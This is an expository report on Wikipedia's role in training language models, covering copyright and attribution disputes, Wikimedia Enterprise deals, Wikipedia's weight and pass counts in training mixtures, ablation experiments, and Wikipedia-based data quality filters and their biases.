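Developers have a strong argument that training doesn't require a licence. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) describes models as identifying facts, ideas and general patterns, none of which copyright protects. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) adds that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet. Wikipedia illustrates the problem, since it has millions of authors, some of them anonymous.

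The American government agrees with the developers on training. In a September filing, the United States (2026) urged Stein not to restrict language models through a mistaken view of fair use, citing the models' contributions to research. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, explains that the government wants courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs. The developers' case is therefore weakest where a chatbot reproduces an article, which is also where the Foundation has concentrated its demands.

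Editors who want credit can answer that they shared their text on that condition. They asked for no money, and credit is one of the few things the licence secures for them. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) cites research suggesting that creators sometimes value credit more than payment. Credit also helps readers check claims, and it can lead them to the site, where some become editors. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) uses Wikipedia to argue that judges who count only the gains from AI overlook the damage to the sources AI depends on. How much links would repair that damage depends on how many people follow them.

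Attribution is harder when an answer comes from a model's weights than when a chatbot has just fetched a page and can link to it. Creative Commons lists several obstacles in the first case: the model no longer has access to the training text, the same fact may appear on thousands of pages, and developers cannot easily measure the influence of any one page.

Creative Commons recommends OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that searches a model's training data for passages that match its output. Such a tool needs access to the training data, which most large developers keep private. A match does not prove that the passage caused the answer. For the licence, though, overlap in wording matters more than causation, because copyright concerns copied expression rather than influence. Hardinges and Bejan (2026), in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, see reasons for optimism about crediting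 sources.

Some people want share-alike to apply more widely, so that companies that build on the commons must add to it. Szkalej and Senftleben describe how this could work in Europe. Copyright holders would reserve their rights through the Article 4 opt-out, then offer a licence that allowed training only if the developer shared the model on the same terms. The developer would have to pass this duty on to everyone who received the model, and they would have to pass it on to their users. Because the duty would be set by contract at each step, it would apply even if neither the model nor its answers contained protected wording.

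The plan is difficult to apply to Wikipedia because of who owns the text. Luth observes that only the editors can opt out, because they hold the copyright. Each could reserve only their own wording. New contributors also build on older text under CC BY-SA, which forbids them to add restrictions to it. Changing the terms for existing articles would probably require a new version of the licence, as it did in 2009. In any case, the opt-out would not bind research organisations using Article 3, and American fair use has no equivalent opt-out.

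In its *CC License Guidance* from September 2026, Creative Commons still recommends the most flexible licence that meets an author's goals, because a stricter one may deter human readers without stopping AI companies. It adds that the only guaranteed way to keep a work out of AI is not to share it.

Creative Commons' alternative is CC Signals, a set of standard requests that authors could attach to their work. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the first draft asked developers at least to cite the training dataset, and asked chatbots to cite and link to the content they use in answers. Other signals covered openness and contributions in return. Creative Commons was still developing the scheme in September 2026. Unlike the licence, a signal can cover uses that copyright does not reach, but developers may be free to ignore it for those uses.

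### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells

A company that pays Wikimedia Enterprise is buying delivery of the text and is still bound by the licence. TechCrunch's *Wikimedia Foundation announces new AI partnerships* describes the product as access at a volume and speed that match technology companies' data needs.

Google became a customer of the Wikimedia Foundation in 2022. The Foundation named several others in January 2026, when Wikipedia turned 25. *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had signed within the previous year, while Amazon and Meta were existing customers the Foundation had not yet announced. The smaller partners included the search company Ecosia and PleIAs, which leads the Common Corpus project.

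Wales said that crawlers collecting AI training data had sharply increased the Foundation's hosting, memory and server bills. The Foundation asked developers to support it financially, to use its interface instead of crawling the site, and to credit Wikipedia for information taken from its articles. The money goes to the Foundation, which runs the servers, rather than to the editors who wrote the text.

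Neither the Foundation nor its customers appear to have published the contracts' attribution terms. A contract could require a customer to link to Wikipedia even where fair use made the licence irrelevant. But the Foundation's bargaining power is limited, since a company that dislikes the terms can go back to the free dumps.

These contracts could also come up in the fair-use dispute, where publishers cite licensing deals as proof that a market for training rights exists and argue that unpaid training destroys it. Sag argues that a deal for access, or one made to avoid a lawsuit, does not establish such a market. Enterprise is clearly an access deal, because the Foundation has no training rights to sell.

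## How much Wikipedia is used in training and what it contributes

Developers have to decide how much of a model's training Wikipedia should take up. Its text is small next to the web, so early developers trained their models on it many times over. The largest openly documented models are now trained on less than one full pass of it. Experiments that add or remove Wikipedia have mostly found smaller effects than its reputation would suggest, though the experiments are hard to interpret for several reasons.

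### Mixture weights and passes

The mixture weight of a source is the share of training tokens drawn from it, and a pass is one complete reading of the source. The two are connected by the length of the training run and the size of the source:

passes = mixture weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. English Wikipedia contained 3 billion tokens and had a weight of 3% in the training mix. That weight implies 9 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or three passes through it, but the paper reports 3.4 passes.

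Rounding can explain that difference. A weight printed as 3% may be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and a size printed as 3 billion tokens anything from 2.5 to 3.5 billion, so the true number of passes could be between 2.1 and 4.2. If the weight was exactly 3%, a source of 2.65 billion tokens would give 3.4 passes. Rounding does not explain every row of the table, however. The web collection WebText2 has a weight of 22% and a size of 19 billion tokens, which gives 3.5 passes, but the paper lists 2.9, so OpenAI probably used some unpublished counts.

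A high weight in the training mixture does not guarantee many passes over the text. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a study of small research models, gave Wikipedia a weight of 6.0%, twice its weight in GPT-3's mixture. But the smallest model trained on only 12 billion tokens in total, so its training covered about a fifth of the 3.62 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The largest trained on 50 billion tokens, which covered a little over four fifths.

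The size of the source in tokens also depends on how the text is split. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of research models, used a training mixture from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and counted 2.7 billion tokens of wiki text in it, whereas Ai2, using a different method of splitting, had counted 2.51 billion. At a weight of 0.04%, a training run of 2 trillion tokens covers those 2.7 billion about 0.3 times, which agrees with the published figure of 0.301.

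Developers count roughly 3 to 4 billion tokens in English Wikipedia. The earlier estimate of 9 billion is much higher, probably because the FineWiki files behind it include tables and the original wikitext.

### From BERT to LLaMA

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained Google's BERT model on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books, so Wikipedia supplied about 76% of the words. Training went through the whole collection about 40 times.

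Two years later, after OpenAI had added 410 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl, Wikipedia made up 3% of GPT-3's training mix. Training covered less than half of that web text (0.44 passes), so a Wikipedia token was still used, on average, nearly eight times as often as a token from the crawl. OpenAI said it sampled more often from sources it considered better, a judgement it made before training.

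*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) repeats English Wikipedia three times, which brings it to 1.5% of the text. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wikipedia, in 20 languages, made up 4.5% of the training mixture for Meta's models. The larger models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, including 2.45 passes over Wikipedia, which implies that the Wikipedia text was about 26 billion tokens long. The smaller models trained on 1 trillion tokens, so they made only about 1.75 passes.

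For some models of this period, only an upper limit on Wikipedia's share of the training data is public. The Falcon models' training data included Wikipedia in a "technical" category, along with scientific papers and patents, that made up 2% of the mixture, according to *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025). The paper also reports that Google had not disclosed the exact proportions for Gemma 2, and Alibaba had not disclosed them for Qwen2.5.

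### Openly documented mixtures of 2025 and 2026

Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers still often weight English Wikipedia heavily, and cited the GPT-3 paper as one of two examples. The largest open mixtures published since then do not appear to weight it heavily. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its open models, Wikipedia and the textbook site Wikibooks together supply 2.51 billion tokens of a pretraining mixture of nearly 6 trillion, or 0.04%. Ai2 had 3.69 billion tokens of this text and used about two thirds of it, without repeating any.

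Much of the fall is due to the size of newer training runs. Giving those wikis GPT-3's weight of 3% in a run of 5.93 trillion tokens would take 48 passes through their text. Ai2 argues that small, valuable sources are more useful in midtraining, a short stage after the main run. Olmo 3's midtraining uses 100 billion tokens, combining the best pretraining data with exercises in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

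The training data for OLMo 2, the previous generation, also included Wikipedia and Wikibooks. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which documents a model was trained on, reports that Ai2 trained the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models on one pass through the pretraining mixture, the 13-billion model on 1.2 passes and the 32-billion model on 1.5. A larger model in the same family may therefore have been trained on each article more often.

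Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, trained the Comma models on a filtered version of the Common Pile, the openly licensed collection described earlier, which includes no general web crawl. Its "Wikimedia" source covers eight English-language wikis, including Wikipedia, Wiktionary and Wikisource. Filtering cut this source from 64.0 million documents to 16.3 million, and from 90.5 GB to 57.4 GB. It cut unofficial dumps from other wikis much more, from 437.5 GB to 13.7 GB.

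To choose the weights, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model for 28 billion tokens on each source that was large enough, and scored it on general tests. They then raised the weights of sources whose models did well, by judgement, and capped repetition at six passes per trillion tokens. They also tried MixMin, which sets weights automatically, and found it no better.

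The team trained on the Wikimedia wikis for the full six passes, which made them 8.6% of the mixture. It trained on wikis outside Wikimedia for four passes, and these made up another 1.4%, so wikis supplied about a tenth of the training tokens. For the final 38 billion tokens, the team used only sources it considered good and raised the Wikimedia share to 15.3%.

| Model or collection | Year | Wiki text counted | Weight | Passes |
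|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | English Wikipedia | 76% | About 40 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile | 2020 | English Wikipedia | 1.5% | 3 |
| LLaMA, larger models | 2023 | Wikipedia in 20 languages | 4.5% | 2.45 |
| Comma v0.1-1T | 2025 | Eight English Wikimedia wikis | 8.6% | 6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | English Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Many recent reports give too little detail to show Wikipedia's share of the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides 23.8 trillion training tokens into English web, multilingual web, code, science and "other", with no entry for encyclopedias. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedia text with news and articles in a row of minor categories. It also states that its percentages describe the planned mixture, and the first stage stopped after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled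 tokens.

In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give the raw size, number of repeats, resulting tokens and share for every source used to train their model, Soofi S. They also list the sources they considered and dropped. They report the planned pool separately from the tokens the model was actually trained on. The first phase used about 20 trillion tokens of a 23-trillion-token pool, so a source listed for one repeat got about 0.87 of a pass.

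Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five small models pretrained with the same recipe on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens. If the data mixture is the same at every size, the largest model was trained on each wiki article about twelve times as often as the smallest. The announcement doesn't give each source's share of the mixture, but Ai2 has released the training data, so readers can calculate the shares.

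### What adding or removing Wikipedia does

The simplest experiment is to train an existing model on more Wikipedia text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) did this with Google's T5 in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. T5 learns by filling in missing text, with 15% of the tokens in each passage hidden in random stretches. Its main training text was C4, a cleaned portion of Common Crawl. They tested T5 on questions without any reference text, so the answers had to come from its parameters.

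Roberts and colleagues found that extra training on Wikipedia had virtually no effect on T5's answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where it was most likely to help because the answers come from Wikipedia articles. They suggested that C4, T5's original training text, already contained many of the articles, and that T5 had trained on it long enough to cover plenty of them.

That can only be part of the explanation. In 2023, The Washington Post analyzed C4 and found about 290 million tokens from wikipedia.org, roughly a tenth of the English edition. T5 trained on about 1 trillion tokens, so it went through those pages about six times. Copies on other websites would add to the total, but much of Wikipedia was probably still new to the model when the extra training began.

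Roberts and colleagues also trained T5 from scratch on Wikipedia alone, for up to 1 trillion tokens. They reported dramatically worse results however long they trained, but gave no scores. If the Wikipedia text held 3 billion tokens, the longest run went through it more than 300 times. They suspected that Wikipedia was too small and that the model overfitted, memorising particular passages instead of learning patterns that apply to new text.

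In another experiment, continued training on Wikipedia sentences did help when the model had to fill in only a hidden name or date in each, instead of random stretches. The 11-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.3 to 51.0 on TriviaQA and from 32.6 to 34.8 on Natural Questions. Training on the same sentences with random gaps brought no significant improvement. The benefit of more Wikipedia text therefore depended on what the model had to predict. Most current models predict every token in order, which matches neither exercise exactly.

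In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out one group of sources at a time, and measured how well each model answered questions. Leaving out Common Crawl, links-based web text or books did the most harm, and the researchers concluded that developers should give varied sources such as books and web pages more priority. Removing Wikipedia did less harm, but it made up only about 1.5% of the Pile, so its removal took away little text, and any copies in the Common Crawl part remained.

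Retraining a large model without each source in turn costs too much. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) instead removed sources from an already trained model, Meta's Llama-2-7B. They reversed the usual training step, adjusting the parameters to make the chosen text less probable. Whenever this damaged predictions on other text, they paused and retrained on that text until the model recovered.

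The researchers stopped when the model predicted the chosen text no better than the original model had predicted a version with its words shuffled. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. In a trial on Wikipedia's mathematics articles, perplexity rose from 5.60 to 28.14 on those articles, from 5.48 to 10.64 on physics articles and from 5.41 to 6.06 on history articles.

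Zhao and colleagues then repeated this for 48 datasets and tested each altered model on 31 benchmarks. Removing Wikipedia noticeably affected the handling of long texts but hardly affected advanced mathematics. They also linked Wikipedia to multilingual ability. They classed sources such as books and GitHub code as having the broadest influence because removing any one of them caused a larger than average decline in more than 70% of the abilities measured. Wikipedia did not meet this threshold.

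They suggested that Wikipedia helps with languages because articles on the same subject in different languages are rough translations of each other. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to apply the result to Comma or Olmo 3, which use only English wikis.

A model that has gone through unlearning also differs from one that was never trained on the text. In the physics result, perplexity nearly doubled on articles that the researchers had not chosen to remove. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that the subjects are related, but it also means that a lower test score may come from damage to other, related knowledge. And their retraining text came from a collection that includes C4, so it may have restored some of the articles they were trying to remove.

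### Copies, benchmarks and repetition

Most of these experiments share three problems, and they do not all push the results in the same direction.

Copies in web crawls make Wikipedia look less useful than it is. Common Crawl contains some of the articles, so a model trained without the Wikipedia dump has still seen part of Wikipedia. Deduplication is meant to remove these copies, but it can miss them if text is lost in conversion. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 consecutive words. A single word missing from one copy breaks about 20 of these runs. If a converter drops one number in every hundred words, about a fifth of the runs no longer match, and the filter keeps both copies.

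Benchmarks can make Wikipedia look more useful than it is, because many of them are built from it. SQuAD, a reading test, uses paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, and Natural Questions pairs real web searches with articles that contain the answers. One of the question-answering groups that Ai2 used to evaluate Olmo 3 has nine tasks, including these two and DROP, which also uses Wikipedia passages. Removing Wikipedia from the training data would probably lower these scores more than it would worsen answers to questions about cooking or tax.

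The problem is worse for a reading test, because the model is supposed to find an answer in the paragraph it receives but may have memorised that paragraph. *PreUnlearn* (2026), a study of how removing some knowledge damages other knowledge, measured perplexity on passages from WikiText-103 and found it consistently low. The study treats this as indirect evidence that the models knew the text, but encyclopedia articles follow regular patterns and may be easy to predict without memorisation.

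Some training mixtures also contain questions from the tests used to evaluate models. The Common Pile includes a collection of exercises, among them SQuAD and Natural Questions, and this collection made up 0.5% of Comma's mixture. Kandpal and colleagues dropped the reasoning test Winogrande from one evaluation because its questions were in the collection. According to Johnson and colleagues, *FreshWiki*, a benchmark for writing articles, reduces the risk of such overlap by using good articles that editors wrote mostly after a cut-off date.

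Raising Wikipedia's weight in the training mixture makes the model read each article more times, unless the run gets shorter or the source gets larger. This makes it hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the quality of the articles or from extra chances to learn the same facts. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), found that repeating a whole dataset up to about four times was almost as good as using new text, and that the benefit then faded. They repeated everything equally, so their figure is only a rough guide to a small source inside a large mixture.

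A cleaner test would fix the number of passes, replace Wikipedia with an equally small source such as textbooks, and remove copies of both from the web text. It would also need repeated runs, since a source with a weight of 0.04% could have a very small effect.

### What the Comma models learned

Comma is an example of a model trained on a lot of wiki text and little general web text. Kandpal and colleagues compared models on tests of different kinds of knowledge. MMLU has exam questions on academic and professional subjects, and ARC has school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in PIQA it picks the sensible way to do a physical task.

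One comparison was between small models that each trained on 28 billion tokens from either the Comma mixture or FineWeb, a filtered web collection. The other was between the 7-billion-parameter Comma model and Meta's original LLaMA of the same size, each trained on 1 trillion tokens.

| Test | Comma, small | FineWeb, small | Comma, 7B | LLaMA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.5 | 29.1 | 42.4 | 34.8 |
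| ARC (harder questions, for the 7B models) | 38.0 | 38.0 | 52.8 | 44.5 |
| HellaSwag | 39.9 | 48.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 |
| PIQA | 65.8 | 73.4 | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| Average of all tests used | 40.8 | 43.7 | 54.7 | 53.4 |

The small models' MMLU scores are close to the 25% that guessing would give, so a lead of 0.4 points means little. The pattern is clearer among the larger models, where Comma led LLaMA by about eight points on each of the knowledge tests and trailed it by 13.6 on HellaSwag. StableLM, another model of the same size, beat Comma on MMLU with 45.2.

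Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the strong scores come from the large amount of relevant scholarly text in the collection. To explain the weak ones, they cite research showing that HellaSwag depends most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Licensing probably contributes too. Many of HellaSwag's scenes come from wikiHow, a wiki of practical instructions. Its licence forbids commercial use, so an openly licensed collection has to leave it out.

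These scores don't isolate the contribution of wikis. Scientific papers from one source, peS2o, made up 27.4% of the mixture, about three times the Wikimedia share, and would also help with exam questions. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from encyclopedia text, which describes things but seldom gives practical instructions.

One of the team's extra experiments bears on when a model should be trained on wikis. They split a run of about 1 trillion tokens into three equal stages, starting with patents and old books and ending with a mixture that was 25% Wikimedia text. By the formula, this model went through the wiki text about eight times, compared with about six for a model whose mixture stayed the same throughout. The staged model averaged 53.5 and the comparison model 53.8. The timing of many other sources also changed, but the extra wiki text at the end brought no visible gain.

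Kandpal and colleagues trained a second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens by running through the same mixture twice, which doubled the passes over the wikis to about twelve. The MMLU score rose from 42.4 to 49.8, but the score on ARC's harder questions fell from 52.8 to 45.8. They consider this much repetition excessive and expect a mixture designed for the longer run to do better.

### Labelling documents with their source

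A developer can also label a document with its source, without changing how often it appears. In ordinary pretraining, a Wikipedia article and an anonymous forum post are presented in the same form, and the model has to infer the kind of text from the wording.

In *Physics of Language Models, Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, which let them count exactly how many facts a model had stored. Adding a large amount of useless text to the training data sharply reduced that number, but putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of the useful documents recovered much of the loss. Nobody had marked the domain as reliable, so the model must have learned from the text itself that documents with that domain name contained facts worth storing.

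*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) applied the idea to real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with a label giving its domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" for a Wikipedia article. The last 10% used documents without labels, because a model that has seen only labelled text performs worse when a user's prompt has no label. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched a normally trained one while using a third less data.

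Later experiments tested which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with each document's full web address matched the average score of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Labels for the document's quality or subject made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the labels' level of detail explained the difference. Finely graded labels, including fine quality scores, gave the same reduction in training tokens as web addresses, while coarse labels gave none. Using both an address and a fine quality score worked no better than using either alone.

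This suggests that a Wikipedia article's full address may be more useful than the domain alone, because it contains the title and so names the subject before the text begins. These experiments measured general scores on mixed web text, so they do not show how much of the gain came from Wikipedia's pages.

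## Using Wikipedia to choose and rewrite other text

Meta's larger LLaMA models trained on about 63 billion tokens of Wikipedia, counting repeats, and about 940 billion tokens of English pages from Common Crawl. Meta also used Wikipedia to choose the Common Crawl pages. It scored them with a small language model trained on Wikipedia, then with a program trained to recognise the kind of page Wikipedia cites, and threw out the pages that scored badly.

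Developers can't read billions of crawled pages, so they need an automatic way to judge quality. Wikipedia is a convenient example of good writing because it is free, large and available in hundreds of languages. But Gururangan, Card and colleagues pointed out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that the papers on GPT-3 and on CCNet, an influential filtering pipeline, both call Wikipedia high-quality without explaining what that means.

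### Perplexity filtering

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline that Facebook built to turn Common Crawl into usable text. The pipeline first deletes repeated paragraphs, which make up about 70% of a crawl, and sorts the remaining pages by language. It then measures how well a model trained only on Wikipedia predicts each page. This is a 5-gram model, which predicts each token from the previous four, based on how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. Facebook trained one for each of 48 languages.

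The measure is perplexity. If a page has N tokens, and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N as it read along, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a model trained on Wikipedia gives the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The passage's perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A string of shopping keywords might get probabilities of 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, for a perplexity of 1,000. Low perplexity therefore means that a page reads like Wikipedia.

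CCNet ranks the pages in each language by perplexity and divides them into three equal parts called head, middle and tail. The head therefore contains a third of a language's pages, whether most of them are good or poor. Wenzek and colleagues set separate boundaries for each language because the models were trained on very different amounts of text, with about 45 times as much for English as for Gujarati.

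The tail contained keyword lists, but also good writing whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums. Wenzek and colleagues therefore did not use perplexity to delete any text. *CCMatrix* (2019), a project that searched the web for sentences and their translations, was stricter and kept only the pages with low perplexity.

Wenzek and colleagues tested the ranking by training word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, on each part. On English word analogies, vectors trained on the head scored 77.9, those trained on the middle 74.2 and those trained on the tail 62.0. The researchers also trained BERT models on either Wikipedia or head pages, which were chosen for their likeness to Wikipedia, and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. On this test, the models trained on head pages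 did better than those trained on Wikipedia. They scored 85.0 against 82.8 in English, with a similar amount of training text, and 64.3 against 57.3 in Urdu, with about twenty times as much.

### Classifiers that learn from Wikipedia or its sources

A classifier learns from two sets of documents, good examples and ordinary web pages. It then gives each new page a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong with the good examples. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's good examples for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books and WebText, its collection of pages linked from Reddit. The ordinary pages came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

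OpenAI did not set a fixed cut-off. It drew a random number for each page, so that a few low-scoring pages would get through. For a page with score s, the rule works out as

chance of keeping the page = 1 / (2 − s)^α

and OpenAI set α to 9. A page with a score of 1 always stays. A score of 0.9 gives a 42% chance, a score of 0.5 less than 3%, and a score of 0 about one in 500. *The Pile* used the same rule with α at 3, which kept 24% of its pages, where a value of 9 would have kept 6%. Its final classifier had only pages linked from Reddit as good examples.

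For LLaMA, Meta instead used a classifier that separated pages Wikipedia cites as references from pages picked at random, and discarded every page that the classifier did not label a reference. *LLaMA* gives few details, so *RedPajama* (2024), an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, had to guess the rest. It extracted 38 million web addresses from English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages, and used them to train a classifier based on single words with fastText, a fast text-classification program from Facebook. It dropped every page that scored below 0.25, which left about as much text as Meta had.

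Wikipedia mostly cites news reports, journal articles and official pages, so this classifier selects text that is more like those sources than like Wikipedia articles.

### Language identifiers

Most pipelines sort pages by language before assessing their quality, and this step also relies on Wikipedia. The fastText language identifier was trained on Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a collection of example sentences) and SETimes (news from south-eastern Europe). It uses short sequences of letters to distinguish 176 languages. Its labels divide languages the same way Wikipedia's editions do.

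CCNet labels each page with its most probable language and discards the page if the language identifier's score is 0.5 or lower. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports using the same identifier to build an English collection. Only 48% of documents remained after this stage, and the identifier accounted for most of the removals. Many of the pages it removed were in other languages, but some English pages also fail.

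Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested ten common filters on 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creators, using one other page from each site. The four language identifiers, including fastText's, all gave their lowest English scores to sites from Asia, even after the researchers allowed for subject matter. Some identifiers mistook the names of people, places and products for another language, and some low-scoring pages printed the same content in English and a second language. The study probably understates how many English pages the identifiers would remove, since it included only pages that fastText already scored above 0.5 for English.

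### DataComp-LM's comparison of reference texts

*DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for methods of choosing training text, tested whether Wikipedia is a good source of examples for a classifier. The team trained several fastText classifiers, each on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages, and changed only the source of the good examples. They removed the headings "See Also" and "References" from the Wikipedia articles, because 90% of the articles contain at least one of them and the classifier might have learned to look only for the headings.

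Each classifier then scored the same pool of web pages. For each classifier, the team kept the top-scoring 10% and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from those pages. The main score averages 22 tests, adjusted so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. MMLU, the exam test described earlier, is not adjusted, so guessing earns about 25.

| Good examples | Main score | MMLU |
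|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| No classifier | 38.3 | 25.4 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (as for GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a machine-written set of instructions and answers. The team took questions and their top-rated answers from ELI5 (Explain Like I'm Five), a Reddit forum. The model trained on text filtered by likeness to Wikipedia scored 5.3 points lower than the one that used this combination. It also scored 2.6 points lower than a model trained without a classifier, though it did slightly better than that model on MMLU.

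The team could not measure how much scores vary between runs. It tried the Wikipedia classifier only at the strictest setting, so a looser cut-off might have done better. The winning examples also had an advantage because they consist of questions and answers, as do most of the tests.

Perplexity filtering did better in a smaller experiment with 1-billion-parameter models. With a scoring model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, it raised the main score from 27.5 to 29.0. The OpenHermes and ELI5 classifier reached 30.2.

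### What pipelines use in 2025 and 2026

The best-known English filters no longer learn from Wikipedia articles. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) lists the DataComp-LM classifier among current methods and stresses that its training examples are not encyclopedic. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, adds teaching material, machine-written textbooks and highly rated web pages to the question-and-answer sets used for that classifier.

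FineWeb-Edu, a web collection from Hugging Face, popularised another approach, in which a large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Developers then train a much smaller model, a classifier, to predict the grades, because grading the whole web with the large one would cost too much. They usually keep pages that score at least 3. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (October 2026) uses FineWeb-Edu's classifier for English.

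Wikipedia is still used for other languages, which have fewer ready-made sets of good questions and answers. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) includes it among the texts used to train its Arabic classifiers. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adds question-and-answer sets derived from Wikipedia so that its classifier will recognise encyclopedic prose. Perplexity filtering is also still used. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of English and French models, sorts French pages by both the head, middle and tail labels and a newer classifier's grade. It keeps 715 billion tokens in the best combinations and discards the rest.

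Wikipedia's style raises a page's score even when the classifier's examples no longer include Wikipedia. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. Three classifiers, FineWeb-Edu's and two from NVIDIA, then scored both versions. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with NVIDIA's. Between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages reached the usual cut-off of 3 although their originals had scored 2 or less. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas checked with FineWeb-Edu's classifier.

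Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz treat this as a flaw, since the information was meant to stay the same. But a clearer page may teach better, so some of the increase could be deserved. The researchers also asked people to grade 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the large language model's. The researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

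### Whose writing the filters favour

Gururangan and colleagues argue that using a quality filter implies a judgment about whose English is good. To test this, they used American high school newspapers, which are similar texts written by people from different places. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 schools, and matched the schools to census and education records. They then rebuilt GPT-3's filter, using equal parts Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the examples of good text, and scored every article with it.

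Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. In a regression on 968 schools, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, each of these differences went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of the adults holding a degree
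- houses worth twice as much
- four times as many pupils

Each effect is small, but they add up. By these estimates, a school in a fully urban county would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county if the urban county also had a graduate share 40 points higher and homes worth four times as much. Under GPT-3's rule, an article that scores 0.41 is about 1.8 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.30.

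The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample covers only schools that used one particular website template. The students' topics mattered far more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

A high score did not mean that a text was reliable. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as accurate or inaccurate, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. The filter also gave prize-winning poetry and plays lower scores than prize-winning non-fiction.

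Wikipedia supplied only a third of the good examples for that filter, so the study cannot show how much of the pattern comes from Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues tested a classifier with Wikipedia alone as its good examples. When they kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, they kept 26% of pages from sites about research and universities and 25% of pages from sites about film production. When they removed the lowest-scoring 10%, they lost 22% of pages from cleaning and similar services. Among personal sites, the pages of sopranos and conductors scored high, while those of wedding planners and dental assistants scored low.

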